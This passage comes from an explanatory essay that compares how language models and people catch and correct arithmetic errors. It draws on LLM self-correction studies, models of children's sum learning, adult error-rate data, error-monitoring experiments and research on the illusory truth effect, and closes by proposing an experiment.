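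*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a possible reason why inserted mistakes are much easier to correct. It reports that weaker models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than a stronger one did, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining mistakes are "deeper". A model that rarely forgets a carry will easily spot a forgotten carry that someone else inserts. Its own mistakes are more likely to come from something it doesn't know or can't do, so it may not find them when it checks its work with the same abilities.

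Most of these tests used open models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. But the tests do show that premise 4 makes the wrong distinction. Some language models correct false sums in their own text without being prompted, though correcting an inserted mistake is weak evidence that a model will catch one of its own.

### Changing what a model has learned

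Ye and colleagues found that a small change to a model's parameters may not be enough to teach it to correct its mistakes. They used LoRA to try to teach this to a model that had trained only on correct solutions. LoRA is a common method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Accuracy rose from 78% to 83% at best, and with the smallest changes it fell to about 65%. A model that had learned from corrections from the start reached 95%.

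Detecting mistakes was much easier to add than correcting them. A very small adjustment was enough for the 99% probe. Ye and colleagues suggest that correction is harder because the model has to revise its internal calculations and find another way forward, which a small adjustment can't teach it. Training all the parameters did teach correction, but it took as much text as the original training.

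Tsui had more success with LoRA. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections shrank its blind spot by an average of 76%. On the school word problems, its accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the mistake was in its own reply. Part of the smaller blind spot came from a fall in accuracy, from 65% to 56%, when the mistake was in the user's message.

The two results may differ because the models had different earlier training. Llama had been trained on a huge collection of ordinary text, which probably included some corrections, and "Wait" was enough to make it use a skill it already had. The model that Ye and colleagues used had not been trained on any corrections, so LoRA had to teach it the skill from scratch.

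Neither experiment tried to remove a particular false sum. If a model has learned that 17 + 25 is 32, developers could train it further on the right answer, using a calculator to generate as many examples as they needed. Training the model on its own answers is riskier because it learns from any mistake it fails to detect, as the small addition models did.

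## How people learn sums and correct themselves

People can catch a false sum by counting, as premise 4 assumes. But how well they remember an answer depends partly on how often it has come up, and they can remember a wrong answer as firmly as a right one.

### How a child learns 3 + 4

In 1984, the psychologists Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager described how a child might choose between recalling a sum and counting it out. In their model, memory links each problem to several possible answers, and some links are stronger than others. A child who hears "3 + 4" first tries to recall an answer, and answers with stronger links are more likely to come to mind. The child gives a recalled answer if its link is strong enough, and counts, for example on fingers, if no link is. Counting strengthens the link between 3 + 4 and the answer the child reached, so recall gradually replaces counting.

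Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, rebuilt this model as a small neural network. In their example, 3 + 4, the network spread its confidence over several wrong answers early in training. These included 3 and 4, repeated from the question; 5, which comes after 3 and 4 in counting; and numbers such as 6 and 8, which came from miscounting.

An invented example shows how practice changes the links. Suppose the links from 3 + 4 to all its answers have a total strength of 20 units, each new answer adds one unit, and the child recalls an answer only if it has at least half of the total. At first the strongest answer is 5, with only a quarter of the total, so the child counts on from 3 ("4, 5, 6, 7"). If the child counts correctly nine times out of ten, and otherwise ends on 6 or 8 equally often, the shares change like this:

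| Answer to 3 + 4 | Share at first | Share after counting 15 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 20% | 11% |
| 5 | 25% | 14% |
| 6 | 20% | 14% |
| 7 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 or 9 | 15% | 11% |

The child can now recall 7 without counting. A child who counts correctly only 60% of the time would need 60 attempts to reach the same point. A child who always starts the count on the 3 itself ("3, 4, 5, 6") would begin to recall 6 after 12 attempts, unless someone pointed out the mistake.

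In Rahman and Shrager's network, finger-counting became more common as counting improved, then less common as recall improved, and finally disappeared. Children seem to count mainly when they find a sum hard. In Siegler's 1986 data, shown in a Macmillan textbook figure, four- and five-year-olds usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2 but usually counted to work out 4 + 3.

In this model of learning, a child learns from how often each answer occurs, as a base language model does, but mainly from the child's own answers. A child who counts reasonably well will produce the right answer more often than any other.

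### Mistakes that follow the textbook

Braithwaite and Siegler, in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, extended this approach to most of primary-school arithmetic. Their computer model, the Unified Model of Arithmetic, recalls answers, counts, and carries out written procedures, sometimes leaving out a step or using a procedure meant for a different kind of problem. Wrong answers also leave traces in its memory, at most half as strong as those of right answers. They created 1,000 simulated pupils and gave each 3,222 problems from an American textbook series, in the order of the books.

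Braithwaite and Siegler argue that children get some problems wrong more often than others because some have more steps that can go wrong and some come up less often in practice. Fractions show the effect of practice most clearly. To multiply two fractions, a pupil multiplies the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, whether or not the bottom numbers are the same. So 3/5 × 1/5 should be no harder than 3/5 × 1/4, yet children get the first problem wrong more often.

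In *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters*, Siegler, Im and colleagues trace this to the problems in textbooks. In three American series, the two bottom numbers were the same in 50% of additions and subtractions of fractions, but in only 4% of multiplications and divisions. Children therefore learn to associate equal bottom numbers with addition, and may keep the bottom number as they would when adding, writing 3/5 × 4/5 = 12/5. In one study, 11- to 14-year-olds got 37% of multiplications and divisions right when the bottom numbers were equal and 58% when they weren't. The simulated pupils showed a similar difference for multiplication, with 55% and 66% right.

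The same thing happens with decimals. In Braithwaite and Siegler's *Testing a Unified Model of Arithmetic*, 26% of children's answers to 5.61 + 23 were 5.84, the result of lining up the last digits and ignoring the decimal point until the end. The computer model gave this answer 21% of the time. About 1% of the decimal problems in textbooks involved adding a whole number and a decimal, compared with 14% that involved adding two decimals.

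People can make all of these mistakes even if their textbooks contain no false sums. The children's error rates depend on which problems they practise, much as GPT-J-6B did better with numbers that were common in its corpus. So how often people see a problem can affect how often they get it wrong, but that doesn't mean their error rate matches the one in their books.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and the researchers designed the computer model to explain such results. But Siegler and colleagues describe some experimental support, from a trial in which randomly chosen seven- and eight-year-olds used a workbook with unusual equations such as "__ = 4 + 3". Five to six months later, they still understood the equals sign better than children who had used an ordinary workbook.

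### Knowing that an answer must be wrong

Young children almost never say that 3 + 4 is 2 or 22. Siegler and colleagues attribute this to a "goal sketch", a rough idea of what a correct method must do and what a sensible answer looks like. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds solved many addition problems and heard whether each answer was right. Nearly all discovered that they could start counting from the larger number instead of from one. None tried a nonsensical method, such as counting the first number twice.

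This is good evidence for premise 4, but only for simple addition. In 1978, American 13- and 14-year-olds taking a national test had to choose whether 12/13 + 7/8 was closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21. Both fractions are slightly less than 1, so the answer is 2, but only 24% chose it. The most common choices were 19, the sum of the top numbers, and 21, the sum of the bottom numbers. When researchers gave pupils of the same age the question in 2014, 27% got it right.

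Pupils' confidence didn't reveal these mistakes either. Siegler and colleagues report that children were "not much more confident" in their right answers to fraction problems than in their wrong ones. Many knew both a correct and an incorrect method and switched between them on nearly identical problems, because they couldn't reliably tell which was correct.

Confidence is a better guide to accuracy with simpler sums, but how much better depends on the child. Rinne and Mazzocco (2014), in *Knowing Right From Wrong In Mental Arithmetic Judgments*, followed 190 children from about age 10 to age 14. Each year, the children quickly judged whether 56 statements such as 25 + 50 = 75 were right and said how sure they were. Children with a mathematics learning disability were "positively sure" of most of their wrong judgements, while other children were much less likely to be. Among children who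 started with similar accuracy, those whose initial confidence matched it better improved more over the next three years. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that these children direct their effort better or learn more from being corrected, but didn't test either explanation.

Some children also repeatedly give the same wrong answer to a sum. In *The effect of a Schema-based method on correcting persistent errors*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave 120 Chinese pupils, most of them about 10 years old, six versions of a test on single-digit addition. They counted an error as persistent if a pupil gave the same wrong answer to the same sum at least twice. By this measure, 33 pupils had persistent errors, such as writing 3 + 5 = 7 three times. Three or more matching answers suggest the pupil has learned the wrong answer, but two could be a coincidence, especially as the pupils had to work as fast as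 possible and most wrong answers are close to the right one.

Sixteen of the 33 pupils then spent 20 minutes a day for 15 days learning sums from pictures and stories. Their average number of persistent errors fell from 1.31 to 0.31. The other 17 had no extra training, and their average stayed at 1.0. The study didn't compare the pictures and stories with ordinary practice, which might have worked as well. But the untrained pupils' errors didn't go away by themselves, which is what premise 4 would lead us to expect.

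### How often adults get simple sums wrong

Adults make mistakes even in sums they have known for years. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, released a free arithmetic game and collected more than 90,000 answers from 513 people in two weeks. Most players were from Argentina, and their average age was 26, although the youngest was 12. For the addition of two different digits, the error rate followed a simple formula:

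error rate in % = 1.6 + 0.071 × (product of the two digits)

For 7 + 8, the product is 56, so the formula gives 5.58%. For multiplication, the error rate starts at about the same level but rises three times as fast:

error rate in % = 1.56 + 0.211 × (product of the two digits)

Doubles such as 8 + 8 and 8 × 8 have their own formulas, which rise more slowly. Together, the formulas give these error rates:

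| Digits | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 2 and 3 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 and 6 | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| 7 and 8 | 5.6% | 13.4% |
| 8 and 8 | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 8 and 9 | 6.7% | 16.8% |

These rates come from a game that rewarded speed, and some of the mistakes were probably typing slips. People who work carefully on paper should do better. But few of the players can have seen a wrong answer in one of every 18 places where they read 7 + 8, so they are unlikely to have picked up their error rate from what they read.

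### Why people say that 7 × 8 is 63

In multiplication, 43% of the players' mistakes were the right answer to a neighbouring problem in the times table. For 7 × 8, the neighbours are 6 × 8 = 48, 7 × 7 = 49, 7 × 9 = 63 and 8 × 8 = 64. These wrong answers were much more common than numbers that were merely close to the right one, such as 55 or 57.

The usual explanation is that people store products in a network of linked memories. According to *Language does arithmetic* (Kraut and Pixner, 2022), thinking of 3 × 6 also partly activates 3 × 5, 3 × 7, 2 × 6 and 4 × 6, and people sometimes give one of those answers instead. Confusion is more likely when the wrong answer has the same tens digit as the correct one, so adults are more likely to accept 12 than 24 as the answer to 3 × 6, which is 18.

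Kraut and Pixner found signs of the same network in 46 children aged about eight or nine, who had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. When the wrong answer had the correct tens digit, whether it came from the same times table affected Italian-speaking children more than German-speaking ones. German speakers say the units before the tens ("three-and-twenty" for 23), so they may pay less attention to the tens digit. This is an unusual case in which the words for numbers, rather than false statements about them, affect which mistakes people make.

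The Unified Model of Arithmetic produces neighbouring answers in another way. A simulated pupil who works out 6 × 9 by adding nines may add only five of them, get 45, and recall that answer the next time. The model's five most common wrong answers to 6 × 9 were 45, 36, 72, 63 and 48, while children's were 45, 56, 63, 36 and 53. The two explanations are compatible, since a child can miscount at first and later confuse one stored product with another.

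### Catching a slip

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from experiments in which people make mistakes because they are hurrying. In a typical task, a person must press a button as fast as possible, with the left thumb for a yellow light and the right thumb for a blue one. In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt found that people could correct most of their mistakes in such tasks without any signal that they had made one. These corrections were also faster than their normal responses to the lights.

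*Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews this work and gives figures from a later experiment. People took an average of 382 milliseconds to press the correct button, but only 179 milliseconds to correct a mistake after making it. The muscles need about 70 milliseconds to complete a press, so the correcting movement began only about 110 milliseconds after the mistake. That is too soon for people to have looked at the light again and started over, so they must have detected the mistake internally, as they made it or slightly earlier.

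Recordings of the brain's electrical activity support this. When someone presses the wrong button, a sharp signal called the error negativity begins before the press is complete and peaks shortly afterwards. Sometimes people stop the mistake in time. The muscle in the wrong thumb then twitches too weakly to press the button, and the other thumb gives the correct answer.

People can't always repair a mistake they notice. Vidal and colleagues describe a 1985 rail accident in France in which a traffic controller let a train leave while another was coming towards it on the same track. The controller realized the mistake almost immediately but had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died.

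People usually respond more slowly after a mistake, but their accuracy doesn't always improve and sometimes gets worse. Vidal and colleagues conclude that a mistake first distracts people for a moment, which makes another mistake more likely if the next task comes too soon, and then makes them more cautious, which makes mistakes less likely.

Pressing the right button is much simpler than doing a sum, and it doesn't allow people to try a different method. Van der Borght, Desmet and Notebaert (2016), in *Strategy Changes After Errors Improve Performance*, therefore asked students to judge multiplications such as 4 × 6 = 28 within 1.5 seconds. After each answer, a green or red circle showed whether it was right, and the students reported whether they had recognized the equation, remembered the product or calculated it. The table shows how often the next answer was right:

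| Method for the next problem | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | 83% | 72% |
| Different method | 77% | 84% |

Changing method after a mistake was associated with better results, and repeating the same method with worse ones. But the students were no more likely to change method after a mistake than after a right answer. The students also chose their own methods, so the study can't show that changing method helped. For example, a student who had stopped paying attention might both repeat the same method and make another mistake.

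All of these are slips, in which someone who knows the right answer gives the wrong one. But a pupil who has learned that 7 + 4 is 10 means to write 10, so there is no conflict between intention and action to notice. The pupil would have to count, or hear the right answer from someone else, to discover the error. The same is true of a language model that has learned a false rule.

### Falsehoods that people have heard before

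Premise 4 also assumes that people who know the right answer will reject a wrong one when they read it. The illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, casts some doubt on this. In the standard experiment, people first read a set of statements and rate, for example, how interesting each one is. Later they judge whether those statements and some new ones are true.

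*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", even when they knew the correct answer. Psychologists had assumed that this happened only when people didn't know the answer. Later studies found similar effects in children and with very obvious facts.

People can also pick up errors from what they read. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and two weeks later gave them stories that contained mistakes, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people sometimes gave the mistakes as answers, even to questions they had first answered correctly. This is one of the closest human parallels to a model trained on text with errors.

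Researchers disagree about how much knowledge helps. One view is that people first search their memory and rely on familiarity only if they find nothing. The other is that familiarity comes first and can stop them from searching at all. Suppose K is the probability that someone retrieves the right knowledge, F the probability that a statement feels familiar enough to accept, and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. The probability of accepting a false statement is then

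(1 − K) × (F + (1 − F)G) if knowledge comes first

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G if familiarity comes first

Take a falsehood that most people can recognize, with K = 0.9 and G = 0.5, and suppose that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3:

| | Accept it the first time | Accept it after repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge comes first | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Familiarity comes first | 14.5% | 33.5% |

The two views therefore differ most on obvious falsehoods. The 2015 study favoured familiarity. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found that, with some changes to the formulas, both views fit the older data about equally well. It then reported two new experiments with 324 people, which used clearly implausible statements to tell the views apart. The results favoured the view that knowledge comes first.

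If that is right, reading "2 + 2 = 5" many times should have almost no effect on an adult, but "7 × 8 = 54" might have some, because people are less sure of the answer. This would resemble the finding that language models learn plausible falsehoods more easily than egregious ones. But the studies of people used facts instead of sums, and people can work out a sum if they doubt their memory. Someone who marks a familiar statement as true in an experiment also might not believe it firmly enough to act on it.

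### People and language models compared

People and models differ less in what they learn from frequency than in how they can check it:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What they learn from frequency | Which answers they have often given or seen, and which method usually goes with a kind of problem | How often each answer follows a question, along with rules that apply to many questions |
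| What they can check against | Objects they can count, written steps, calculators and other people | Worked steps, other sums they have learned, and code or other tools if they have access to them |
| When checking starts | Almost at once for many slips, but often not at all for wrong beliefs | Often only after a prompt in ordinary assistants, and without one in many reasoning models |
| Whether a correction lasts | It can change what the person remembers, but a well-learned mistake may take days of practice to remove | It lasts for the rest of the conversation at most, unless developers use it in further training |

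The original argument is most convincing about counting objects, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone has written. The answer a model gets by running a program doesn't depend on that either, so learning from text doesn't by itself prevent a system from checking a sum against something other than text. But a model can only use the tools its developers or users have provided, whereas a person can decide to fetch something to count.

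The results on when people and models start checking are hard to compare directly. In the button experiments, people knew beforehand that they should correct their mistakes, although nobody told them when they had made one. The models in *Self-Correction Bench* had no such instruction, and most of them did much better when the word "Wait" appeared after the mistake. Some of the apparent difference could therefore come from the instructions. People's fastest corrections also fix a wrong thumb movement. A model has no equivalent of this, although random sampling can make it print a token to which it gave a low probability.

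People have a clearer advantage in how long a correction lasts. A child who counts again and gets 7 strengthens the link between 3 + 4 and 7, which makes 7 a more likely answer next time. A model that corrects itself in a conversation fixes that answer but doesn't change what it will say in later conversations. However, a child who miscounts strengthens the link to the wrong answer, whereas giving one user a wrong sum doesn't make a model more likely to give it to the next.

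No study seems to have taught people and language models from the same partly false set of sums. Rahman and Shrager based a network on a theory of how children learn, but they didn't train it on false sums or compare it with new data from children. Braithwaite and Siegler compared their model's answers with children's on the same problems, but it isn't a language model, and it learned from textbook problems and feedback on its answers rather than from text with errors.

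A fair test would need an unfamiliar operation, because adults already know how to add. Researchers could invent a symbol that means "double the first number and add the second", so that 3 and 4 give 10, and show people and small models the same examples without explaining the rule. In one version, 30% of the answers would be wrong at random. In another, the same share would follow a false rule, such as doubling the second number instead, which gives 11. The people and models would then answer old and new problems and mark any examples that seemed wrong. Some people could also use counters to work out the answers, and some models could run code. If premise 4 is right, people should reject the false examples more often than models that have learned the operation equally well, even without counters.
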